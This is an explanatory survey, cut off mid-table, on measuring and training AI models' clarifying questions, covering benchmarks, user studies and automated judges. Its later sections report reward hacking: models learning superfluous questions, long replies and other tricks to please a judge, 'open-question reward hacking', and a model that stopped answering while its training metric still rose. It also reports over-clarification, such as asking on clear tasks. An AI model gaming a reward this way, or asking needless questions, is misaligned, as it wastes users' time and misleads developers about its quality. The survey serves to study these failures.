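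Missing information affected DeepSeek-R1 even when it didn't ask for it. On the easier set, when it tried to solve problems despite a missing premise, its reasoning was more than twice as long as for complete problems.

This test also shows why overall accuracy is a poor summary. Huang and colleagues counted a response as accurate if the model asked about an incomplete problem or didn't ask about a complete one. The best result was 67%, but about 72% of the problems were incomplete, so a model that asked about every problem would have scored about 72%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving equal weight to tasks the agent should carry out, tasks it should decline and tasks it should ask about, so an agent that always does the same thing can score at most a third.

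### When a prompt or training favours asking

If models ask too little, one obvious remedy is to tell them to ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4. The paper describes one strategy as asking when the model detects ambiguity, but the prompt is much stronger. It tells the model that the queries will be ambiguous and that it should "always clarify all the ambiguities" and make no assumptions. The baseline prompt gives no guidance about ambiguity.

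The simulated user has a list of preferences for each request. It answers a question if the list covers it, and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgement. It also corrects a response that conflicts with the list, so the baseline can recover from a wrong guess. The table compares results on AmbigQA with those on nvBench 2.0, where the model has to turn data into a chart.

| | AmbigQA, no guidance | AmbigQA, always clarify | nvBench, no guidance | nvBench, always clarify |
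|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 29.6% |

The last three counts are averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions are weighted more heavily the later they come. On AmbigQA, the instruction reduced wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. On the chart tasks, accuracy was about the same, and more conversations were free of faults. A chart has a limited number of choices, such as which column goes on which axis, so a model has less to keep asking about.

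Every request in this study was ambiguous, so none could be compared with a fully clear version of the same request. The repeated questions still provide some of the same evidence. Once the user has settled a point, the request is clear on that point, and a model that asks about it again isn't responding to missing information. In some conversations, the user explained which sense of "why" they meant, and the model kept dividing that sense into finer ones. In others, the model correctly worked out what the user wanted but still asked them to confirm it.

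A prompt that also told GPT-5.4 which questions to skip did better. On AmbigQA, it raised the share of fault-free conversations to 39.5%, with an average of 2.1 turns and 64.7% accuracy.

Training can also change how readily a model asks. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which includes 400 questions from mathematics, medicine and other fields with important details removed or made vague. A checklist records the missing details for each question, and a simulated user reveals them only when the model asks. Questioning counts as redundant if the model asks an unnecessary question after resolving everything on the checklist.

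They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with a reward based on such checklists. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of examples with redundant questioning rose only from 0.3% to 3%. But on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the trained model asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, and on 37.5% of the clear ones, up from 0%.

The reported fractions fit a test with 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. After correcting for the 0%, d-prime was about 1.9 before training and 1.7 after. The training seems to have taught the model to ask about useful details, but these results don't show that it got better at deciding whether to ask. Eight clear tasks are too few to be sure either way.

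### Agents on longer tasks

Questions are more disruptive when an agent is working on its own, because it may have to stop until someone replies. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied this with office work, software repair and tasks that require several online tools. They removed one or two details from a complete task and ran agents on the incomplete version several times to see whether the deletion mattered. They called a missing detail "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed without it, "divergent" if the agents sometimes succeeded but the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded anyway.

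Some deletions produced a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18–34" becomes "Find me all users," which an agent has no reason to question. The researchers filtered these out. Of the 285 tasks they kept, 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

When the agents could ask a simulated user questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 97% of runs on the online-tool tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both models' success rates rose by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions in each run where it asked, compared with 1.11 for Sonnet. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11%, and its success rate did not rise. These rates of asking may be higher than normal because the agents were told that details might be missing and that they should ask for any that were.

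The benign tasks are rough substitutes for complete twins. On office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs when the missing detail was outcome-critical and 58% when it was benign, a d-prime of only 0.44. When the agent had to write a plan first, it asked more often in benign runs (88%) than in outcome-critical ones (77%). However, this set had only 15 benign tasks, and an agent may not realize at the start that it will find the missing detail later.

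Pu and colleagues also had an automated judge look for three signs of over-clarification:

- **Redundant questions:** the agent repeats a question or asks about something the user has already told it.
- **Unnecessary questions:** the agent asks about information that the task already states.
- **Excessive cost:** the agent asks at least three questions and gains little for each one.

The judge found over-clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also found that GPT-5.2 had asked too little in 21% of those runs, which is possible because an agent can ask several unnecessary questions and still leave out the important one.

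Sonnet also asked more questions when the user seemed more available. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The average ranged from 0.99 questions per run for outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user to 0.22 for benign tasks with the executive. A model with a fixed quota of questions would not show this pattern.

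More recent work suggests that the ask rate depends on the whole system, not just the model. *AM-Bench* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks in four harnesses (the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools). On the incomplete versions, the average ask rate was 8.5% to 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so an evaluator who changes both at once can't tell which one caused a difference in ask rate.

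In the most recent results, from November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, and ten of them succeeded on at most 30% of the synthetic tasks that called for a question. The best models did very well on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-6.1 Sol handled both tasks correctly in 42 of the 45 pairs whose tasks differed by one fact about the situation, while the weakest model did so in one. These pairs test decisions to act or stop as well as decisions to ask, and all of them are about NFTs, so they don't show how well the same models judge everyday requests.

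### Where the benchmarks fall short

A detail removed from a question may not be needed to answer it. On AskBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer to 57% of the incomplete questions, but it had obtained every missing detail in only about 12% of the cases where it gave an answer, so it must often have answered correctly without some of them. In one sample question, the researchers removed a patient's age and medical history from a request to interpret an ECG. Those details might matter to a doctor, but if the ECG is clear enough, a model that doesn't ask for them may still be right. A benchmark that expects a question about every deleted detail would then reward unnecessary questions.

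When the missing detail is a rule, agents may finish a task without asking about it. *AM-Bench* removed restrictions, such as a ban on using certain data, from one group of tasks but still counted breaking them as failure. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks but succeeded at none. They rarely asked about restrictions, though it is debatable whether a careful person would have asked about an unmentioned ban.

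Requests with deleted details may also differ from those people write. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested this by having a model rewrite real users' clear research queries as vague ones. GPT-4o then tried to tell each rewritten query from the vague one the user had originally written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the wording was realistic, but it doesn't show that the model left out the same details that people do.

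Simulated users are a further weakness, because they usually reply to every question immediately, even if only to tell the model to use its judgement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may follow idealized norms of conversation. A real user might answer the first question, ignore the second and leave at the third. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore simulates users with different amounts of patience, so an assistant may get to ask only a few questions.

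The model used to simulate the user can also change a score considerably. When Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with an ordinary simulated user, its accuracy was 63% if GPT-5 simulated the user and 45% if the smaller model Phi-4 did. When the simulated user could answer only from a list of preferences, accuracy was 62% with either model.

The labels are open to dispute. Wu and colleagues had two people respond independently at each point in their conversations. Among the pairs of responses that a third person judged equally complete, 23% used different strategies. When asked about PepsiCo's main competitor, for instance, one person asked whether the user meant drinks or snacks, and the other named a competitor for each. A benchmark that accepted only the question would mark a good answer as wrong. A request can also be ambiguous for one model but not for another.

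Automatically generated labels also contain errors. Eight people checked the conversations in *Knowing When Not to Answer* and found that some lists of required details included items that only confirmed what anyone would assume. A model that sensibly went ahead without them would have counted as answering too soon. After repairs, 423 of the benchmark's original 504 conversations remained. Evaluators who build matched pairs can guard against this by having several people say whether they would ask a clarifying question, and separately reporting the pairs on which those people disagree.

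## Can users and automated judges tell a useful question from an empty one?

Rerunning conversations with different answers takes work, so developers often ask users how satisfied they were or have an automated judge rate the questions instead. Users know what they want and whether they have already said it. But they normally see only the response to the answer they gave, so they can't tell whether a different answer would have led to the same response.

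### Satisfied users and faulty recommendations

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people treat the recommendation that follows. In the experiment, 180 people used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

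Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the user hadn't stated. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock on the door within a week. The assistant could ask whether they wanted to fit it themselves or have someone else do it, and either was possible in time. The researchers wrote paragraphs for both preferences, including some that broke the requirement. One of these recommended that the user fit the lock themselves, but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

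Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, and the other was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. The recommendations they received always followed the preferences they had given. Where the assistant hadn't asked, a preference was picked at random. Participants could still see the requirements when they then marked the parts they wanted changed or chose to use the response as it was.

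| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Mean time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Mean time on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Confidence in using the response unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
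| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Of people who got no questions, 39% accepted a faulty response, which is close to that 43%, so most of the extra acceptance involved faults in things the assistant had asked about. People also named those faults less often when they requested changes (23% against 37%).

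Several other comparisons found no clear difference. People who got no questions named the planted fault in 38% of faulty responses, compared with 30% for people who answered questions. When the researchers later explained the faults, the first group said they had noticed 50% of them and the second group said 40%. Both differences could be due to chance, although a larger study might confirm them. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they opened the sources, how useful they found the responses, how much mental effort they reported or how much they trusted the assistant.

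The experiment therefore shows that people accepted more responses after answering questions, but not that they became worse at spotting faults. Calculated from the acceptance rates, d-prime, a measure of how well people distinguished correct responses from faulty ones, was about 0.6 without questions and 0.7 with them. This estimate is rough because people could also reject a correct response that didn't suit them. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of cases to 11% after questions.

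The experiment also doesn't show how people react to empty questions, because its questions were good ones. GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each part of a decision. Two researchers rated each candidate on whether the preference it asked about could affect the recommendation, and kept the highest-rated one. Participants rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. The assistant also followed their answers, so its recommendations suited them better and some of their extra satisfaction was deserved. But they were also more willing to accept recommendations that broke requirements visible on the screen, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether a response is correct.

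Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the assistant has understood them well enough and that the matter is settled, or they may check a paragraph less carefully because it visibly matches their preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding a group that answers the same questions but gets recommendations chosen without regard to the answers would help, and would also come closer to testing empty questions.

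The results may not carry over to other kinds of mistake. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, so the researchers used only broken requirements in the main experiment. Participants also didn't have to live in the apartment or use the lock they chose.

### Better and worse questions in web search

Studies of web search have compared good questions with bad ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 89 people carried out search tasks, most of them with a box above the results that showed a question and clickable answers. Two experts wrote questions of low, medium and high quality, and the researchers kept only those that users in a pilot study placed at the same level.

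One task was to find out about Bellevue, a city in Washington State. A low-quality question was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" A middling one was whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, with "No, Bellevue in Washington" as a possible answer. The high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from.

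Users clicked an answer to 26% of the low-quality questions, 66% of the medium-quality ones and 63% of the high-quality ones. They evidently recognized many of the low-quality questions, but they clicked answers to medium-quality and high-quality questions at about the same rate.

Satisfaction ratings were less informative. On a five-point scale, sessions with only low-quality questions averaged 3.00, those with no questions 3.33, and those with only high-quality questions 3.65. Individual ratings varied widely, and the paper does not mark these differences as significant. Asking people whether the system had been helpful separated the sessions better. Replies were positive 22% of the time when all the questions were low-quality and 72% when all were high-quality. These groups may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 23 and 25 sessions.

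When the system showed a question at every step, most sessions mixed high-quality and low-quality questions. Satisfaction averaged 3.17 in sessions that included low-quality questions and 3.32 in those that included high-quality ones, but many sessions counted towards both averages. An evaluator can't tell from a single rating at the end of a conversation which questions were empty.

Poor questions may also affect how people receive later ones. In sessions where a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, 56% of replies about helpfulness were positive, compared with 65% in sessions where it followed another high-quality one. This fits the idea that users who have been asked several empty questions take less interest in a necessary one.

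*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Low- and middling-quality questions did harm, and the researchers suggest that asking nothing may be better than asking those.

The low-quality question about Bellevue was easy to recognize because it was about the wrong place, but a question about who will read a paragraph with three typing errors is on topic and easy to answer. These studies therefore don't show whether people would notice that such a question is empty.

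### Clicks, patience and silence

People will answer many questions if they expect to benefit. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, built a system that asked about products until it found the one the user wanted. Users were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product description, and a wrong answer may make the result worse.

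Data from real products are hard to interpret because users choose whether to respond. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), which used logs from a web search engine, reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people interacted with a clarifying question than for the search engine overall. According to the paper, this comparison is not fully representative. People may have clicked mainly on questions that suited them, and the figure leaves out everyone who ignored a pointless one.

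A user's silence is just as hard to interpret. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used an agent that started conversations about their plans for the day. Of 336 conversations, 32.4% ended with the agent's last message unanswered, and ten of the 12 sometimes didn't fully answer its questions. They may have found the questions pointless or been busy. In one case, the agent replied so quickly that the user may not have had a chance to answer its earlier question. Many of its questions were also meant to prompt reflection rather than to clarify.

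*Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an agent that healthcare professionals used to query patient data. The agent asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions users wrote themselves, but after fewer than 2% of ready-made or suggested ones, which suggests that it asked mainly when the wording was unclear. Users and the agent resolved 40 of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 of them in one round. But an exchange can be resolved even when the agent didn't need to ask.

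### What automated judges score

Automated judges can read the whole conversation, but their scores depend on what they are instructed to look for. Many check only whether a response contains a question. Su and Cardie measured how rarely models ask about ambiguity by having a judge mark any response that "asks the user for clarification, more information, or disambiguation". This was a sensible way to count questions, but it would count an idle question the same as a necessary one.

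Automated judges detect fairly well whether a response asks for clarification or lists several readings of a question. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions about images, the judge agreed with two people on 89% to 91% of responses (Cohen's kappa 0.76 to 0.80).

Other judges score quality. In Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, a judge rates questions for search systems from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. Three of them show how much the definition matters:

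- **Clarity:** the question is well formed and easy to understand.
- **On-topic:** it stays on the subject of the request, whether or not it helps to clarify anything.
- **Usefulness:** the answer is likely to improve the system's response.

The judge's scores for usefulness, clarity and staying on topic tended to rise and fall together, even though an empty question could score ten for clarity and staying on topic and one for usefulness. The correlation with overall quality was 0.90 for usefulness, 0.85 for clarity and 0.81 for staying on topic. Good questions may tend to be good in every way, or a general impression may affect all the judge's scores. An evaluator could test these explanations by including questions that are clear and on topic but whose answers can't matter.

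An automated judge with detailed instructions can still favour a useless question. In one of the agents that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for comparison, a judge chooses among several candidate questions. Its prompt says to look for a genuine ambiguity that the conversation hasn't already resolved, and to penalize questions that repeat known information. This should rule out asking how many people are coming after the user has requested a table for four. But the prompt also says to prefer questions that would "maximally narrow down the user's true intent", which is close to asking for the highest information gain. The judge could therefore favour asking "Morning or afternoon?" even when the office books its rooms only for whole days and the answer wouldn't affect the booking.

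### How well judges agree with people

Agreement is somewhat lower when a judge has to assess quality. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which also concerns questions about images, a GPT-based judge and human annotators agreed on the quality of clarifying questions 84% of the time (kappa 0.66).

Siro and colleagues also compared their judge with crowdworkers, who ranked questions from four language-model methods and one set of human writers by helpfulness. The judge and the crowdworkers both put the same GPT-4 method first and the human-written questions last. This supports using the judge to compare systems, but evaluators that rank systems similarly can still disagree about many individual questions.

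The human-written questions may have done badly because of their form. About 81% of them called for a yes or no, while 73% of the questions from the winning method offered several options. Language models may also favour text written by models, but the crowdworkers reached the same verdict, so that can't be the whole explanation. In a more direct check, which measured search quality using simulated answers, questions from the winning method gave better results on most measures than questions from a plain GPT-4 prompt.

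Agreement among automated judges is weaker evidence. Siro and colleagues ran GPT-4o as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge, and the three judges' usefulness scores had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.92 for every source (1 is perfect agreement). But three copies of one model probably make the same mistakes. In a comparison of simulated users' answers with human ones, the three judges largely agreed about which sounded more natural, and so did the human annotators, but the two groups agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

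The choice of human raters also affects how closely an automated judge appears to agree with people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined 1,600 text summaries rated by two groups. One automated judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were also reliable, so careless rating alone doesn't explain the gap. Annotators can check a summary against the original text without guessing what its reader wanted, but when they rate a clarifying question, they often have to guess what the user wanted. The users themselves would be better raters for that part of the judgement.

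Asking which of two responses is better can separate a poor question from a reasonable one, but it may not show which of two reasonable questions the assistant needed to ask. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for training models to clarify requests, had GPT-5, experts and general users compare its responses with those of other models. GPT-5's judgments broadly matched those of the people. Comparisons with stronger models produced more ties, because people often found both responses similarly useful when the other model also asked a reasonable question.

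A judge that is too lenient inflates every score. *The RAT* (2026) found this with judges of systems that look up documents before answering. The judges recognized most successes but also passed many failures, so they overestimated how often the systems succeeded. Suppose a judge of clarifying questions passes 95% of useful ones and 30% of empty ones. If half of a model's questions are useful, the judge will pass 62.5% of them. An evaluator who has measured both error rates against reliable human labels can correct for this:

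share useful = (share passed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the proportion of useful questions that the judge passes and *f* is the proportion of empty ones. Here the result is (62.5% − 30%) / (95% − 30%), or 50%. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with the new model. A model trained to please that judge may produce far more of the empty questions that it passes.

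### One request, two rubrics

Developers can avoid some of these problems by telling the judge what the question should obtain. Imagine that a user pastes in a lasagne recipe for four and asks the assistant to scale it up for a party. The assistant needs to know how many people will eat. A rubric, or set of scoring instructions, could use either of these rules:

- **Presence rule:** the response asks a clarifying question.
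- **Missing-fact rule:** the response asks how many people the recipe should serve if the user hasn't said so, and otherwise scales the recipe without asking anything.

| What the user has said | What the assistant does | Presence rule | Missing-fact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For a party" | Asks, "Could you tell me more about the party?" | Pass | Fail |
| "For a party" | Asks, "Do you prefer a rich or a light sauce?" | Pass | Fail |
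| "For a party" | Asks, "How many people are coming?" | Pass | Pass |
| "For a party of twelve" | Asks, "How many people are coming?" | Pass | Fail |
| "For a party of twelve" | Scales the recipe for twelve | Fail | Pass |

The presence rule gives the same mark to all four questions and penalizes the assistant that had no reason to ask. The missing-fact rule is about as easy for a judge to apply, but someone has to identify the missing fact for every request. Zhao and colleagues did this with the checklists in AskBench.

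The missing-fact rule can still be unfair. The vague question about the party fails, even though it might lead the user to mention that twelve people are coming. An assistant that lists the quantities for eight, twelve and sixteen people also fails, though some users would prefer that to a question. The rule also passes an assistant that asks for the number and then ignores it. To catch this, an evaluator can run an answer-swap test with the replies "twelve" and "twenty" and give the judge both recipes. The judge can then check whether each one serves the right number of people, instead of guessing from the wording whether the answer would be useful.

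## How does rewarding questions turn asking into a ritual?

A scoring rule that only checks whether a response contains a question can mislead an evaluator. It can do more harm as a training reward, because training changes the model to score well on it. One possible result is ritualized questioning, a learned habit of asking that no longer depends on whether anything is unclear. This can happen even if nobody wants pointless questions, because some rewards give a response a higher score for including an unnecessary question.

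### The arithmetic of a bonus

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus of 0.2 if it asks a clarifying question first. When a request is clear, it answers correctly 90% of the time whether or not it asks, so it averages 0.9 points if it answers straight away and 1.1 if it asks first. When a request is unclear, it is right 50% of the time if it guesses and 90% if it asks, which gives averages of 0.5 and 1.1. Asking scores higher in both cases, so the model does best by always asking and gains nothing by learning to tell clear requests from unclear ones.

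Developers might try to fix this by subtracting something for the extra turn, but a small penalty doesn't change the outcome.

| Bonus | Penalty | Clear request: ask / answer | Unclear request: ask / answer | What scores best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.10 / 0.90 | 1.10 / 0.50 | Always asking |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.05 / 0.90 | 1.05 / 0.50 | Always asking |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.50 | Asking only when the request is unclear |
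| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.50 | Never asking |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.50 | Asking only when the request is unclear |

Let *g* be the increase in the chance of a correct answer that comes from asking, *b* the bonus and *c* the penalty. Asking pays when

*g* + *b* > *c*.

On a clear request *g* is zero, so the model earns points by asking whenever the bonus is larger than the penalty, even though the question takes up the user's time. Only the difference between the two matters, so a bonus of 0.2 with a penalty of 0.25 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.05 with no bonus. This is the break-even rule again, with the bonus subtracted from the penalty.

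The way developers count questions affects how many the model asks and how it groups them. If they give the bonus once per conversation, a second question adds no reward. If they add 0.2 for every question and subtract 0.05 for every extra turn, three questions in separate turns bring the average reward on a clear request to 1.35, while three in one message bring it to 1.45, so the model scores higher by sending the user a list of questions.

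A high success rate can hide inefficient questioning. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that accounts for how efficiently models ask questions, found that Llama 4 Scout had a high success rate but a lower overall reward because its conversations were longer.

The habit can also be hard to undo. Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same request and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If one response in ten asks a question about a clear request, the group averages 0.92 points, and the response with the question is 0.18 above that. Training therefore makes questions more common. Once all ten responses ask, the group averages 1.1 and the bonus has no further effect. A penalty for asking that developers add at this stage has no effect either, because it lowers every score equally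 and the group contains no direct answer for comparison.

A real reward can have a milder version of the problem. After training, Zhao and colleagues' model asked about more of the clear tasks than it had before. During training, it earned 0.8 to 1 point for a question about something on the checklist of missing details, lost 0.8 points for an irrelevant question, and lost 2 for answering when it should still have been asking. A model that couldn't tell what was missing therefore lost fewer points by asking something irrelevant than by answering. The training requests all had missing details, so the model also had no chance to learn to answer complete requests directly.

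They trained a second model to identify and correct false claims in requests. It asked unnecessary questions on 46% of similar test requests, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Zhao and colleagues describe the drop in direct answers to clear tasks as a conservative bias, which developers could adjust based on how much an interaction costs.

### Why the wording becomes generic

A model can earn a bonus for a question only if the automated judge detects it. Suppose the judge detects "Could you tell me more about what you need?" 99% of the time, but "8:15 or 8:40?" only 85% of the time because it is so short. With a bonus of 0.2, the vague question earns 0.198 on average and the precise one 0.170. The precise question can easily make up the difference when the request is unclear, because its answer improves the result. But when the request is already clear, no answer improves the result,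 so training favours the vague question.

The vague question also fits any request, so every request in the training set can reinforce the same words. Training reinforces a question about drop-off times only when somebody writes about a drop-off. A model that gets a bonus for asking is therefore likely to settle on a few stock phrases, unless the reward also depends on what it asks.

Some developers also have the judge score a question's quality. *SpeakRL* (2025), a method for training agents to ask about vague requests, uses a language model to do this. A quality score should reduce the reward for stock phrases, but questions can then drift towards whatever wording the judge rates highly. Rewards for information carry a similar risk, which *InfoPO* (2026) calls "open-question reward hacking". A broad question may draw a long reply that changes the model's next step a lot without supplying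 the missing detail.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call a related failure template collapse. They studied the reasoning that AI agents write before they act, and found that it could look varied while hardly depending on the task. To separate the two, they divide the entropy of the text into two parts:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*).

*X* is the input and *Z* is the text the model writes. *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures how much the text varies for the same input. *I*(*X*; *Z*), the mutual information, measures how much the text reveals about the input. Template collapse means the mutual information is low while the text still varies.

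The same formula works for clarifying questions. Suppose an assistant has four ways of saying "Could you tell me more?" and picks one at random for each request. Its questions have an entropy of 2 bits, but their mutual information with the requests is zero. A second assistant receives four kinds of request equally often and asks a different, suitable question for each. Its questions also have an entropy of 2 bits, but their mutual information with the requests is also 2 bits. An evaluator who counted different wordings would find the two assistants equally varied.

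Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a matching test. They take the texts a model wrote for, say, 64 inputs and calculate how probable each text would be given each input. If the most probable input is usually the real one, the text depends on the input. If the model has collapsed into templates, the most probable input is the real one only about once in 64 tries. An evaluator could test questions the same way by shuffling them and trying to match each one to its request. Stock phrases would fail this test, but an idle question would still pass if it quoted the user's words.

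In their experiments, mutual information correlated positively with final performance (0.39), while the usual entropy measures correlated slightly negatively. They trace template collapse to inputs for which all the sampled responses earn nearly the same reward. The reward then gives training little direction, so the parts of the training procedure that affect all inputs alike have more influence. A bonus that every response earns could contribute to this, because it doesn't distinguish one response from another. Choosing inputs whose responses earned more varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance.

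### Needless questions that please a judge

Superfluous questions can appear even when training doesn't reward asking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to imitate human speakers, rather than assist them, by predicting what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model wrote 16 candidate replies at each point, and an automated judge compared them with what the person had said. A reply could receive up to 1 point for having a similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the same information.

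The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 if the model wrote out its reasoning first. But the model got worse at predicting what people really said. The log-probability it gave to the real replies (lower means less likely) fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 after training with the judge, and to −10.2 after training with both the judge and written reasoning. Training directly on the real replies, without a judge, raised it to −1.72. In a blind comparison with real replies, the models trained with the judge never won.

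The researchers noticed several tricks, including superfluous clarifying questions, very long replies, needless repetition of details, and multiple alternative replies in parentheses. An extra question may have helped by giving the judge more material to match with the real reply, but the researchers did not test this. When they blocked some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others.

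The researchers don't report how often the model asked such questions, so the study shows only that this can happen. The model and the judge were both versions of the same small model, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tricks worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training. So a better judge would probably have resisted these particular tricks, though a model trained against that judge might have found new ones.

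The researchers had some evidence to support their choice of judge. On the two qualities they rewarded, Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. They left out style and intention because agreement with people was weaker on those qualities. But checking a judge on ordinary replies doesn't show how it will score the unusual replies that a model produces after hundreds of training steps.

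### A model that kept asking

An older experiment shows how learning to ask questions can make a model worse at answering. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), a small model, Mistral 7B, asked up to three questions of a second model playing a person with a detailed biography. GPT-4, which could see the biography, wrote an ideal answer to that person's request. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each person and request, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the small model on the questions in that conversation.

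The researchers were concerned that the model might lose the ability to answer and always ask questions, so they also trained it on answers it had written itself. After two rounds of this training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses better than the original model's in 72% of comparisons.

When the researchers trained a version on the questions alone, its final responses got worse from round to round. In one example, an astrophysicist called Zara wants to know how to prepare for a job interview. The model asks about her background, and she mentions her research in the Andes and her love of sailing. When it is time to answer, the model asks how she plans to highlight her research and bring up her sailing in the interview.

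The training measure kept improving even though the new model had stopped answering, because the measure used the original model to calculate how probable the ideal answer was after each conversation. Developers who looked only at that measure would have thought the training was working.

The experiment shows why developers should check what a model does after asking questions, as well as the questions themselves. It doesn't show whether a model can learn when to ask, because the prompt told the model to reply only with questions until it was time to answer. Mistral 7B is also very weak by current standards.

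### CLARITI and its four rewards

A more detailed reward can block several of these shortcuts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built one for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks users questions about software faults and passes the answers to a separate coding agent. Before designing the reward, they studied which missing information mattered most to the agent and which questions users could answer.

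For the first part, they listed six kinds of information that a fault report might lack: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, reproduction steps, version and environment, and external references. In the test mentioned earlier, the agent worked from 700 reports that lacked some of these. To rank the six kinds, the researchers used Shapley values, a game theory method that divides the credit for a result among its contributors by averaging the difference each one makes across many combinations of the others.

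Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). The researchers suggest that an error message may help by pointing the agent to the code that failed. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so they treat the order as a trend and not as an established ranking. The values also measure association, so they don't prove that adding an error message would produce the same gain.

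For the second part, they compared questions whose answers appeared in the full report with questions whose answers did not. Answerable questions tended to share four features:

- They ask for evidence the user can share, such as an error log.
- They ask for exact values, such as the version of Python.
- They ask for something small, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault.
- They ask for something the user can do or observe, such as running a test and copying the output.

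"What is the middleware execution order?" is an example of an unanswerable question. It is precise and on topic, but someone reporting a fault is unlikely to have that information. The full report is only a stand-in for what users can supply, since a real user might be able to provide details that the report omits, or be unable to find one that it contains.

The researchers first trained CLARITI on 3,000 examples of suitable questions. The model learned to ask, but it often asked stock questions or asked about details already in the report. They then trained it with GRPO and a reward that scores each set of questions in four stages.

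| Stage | Score | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
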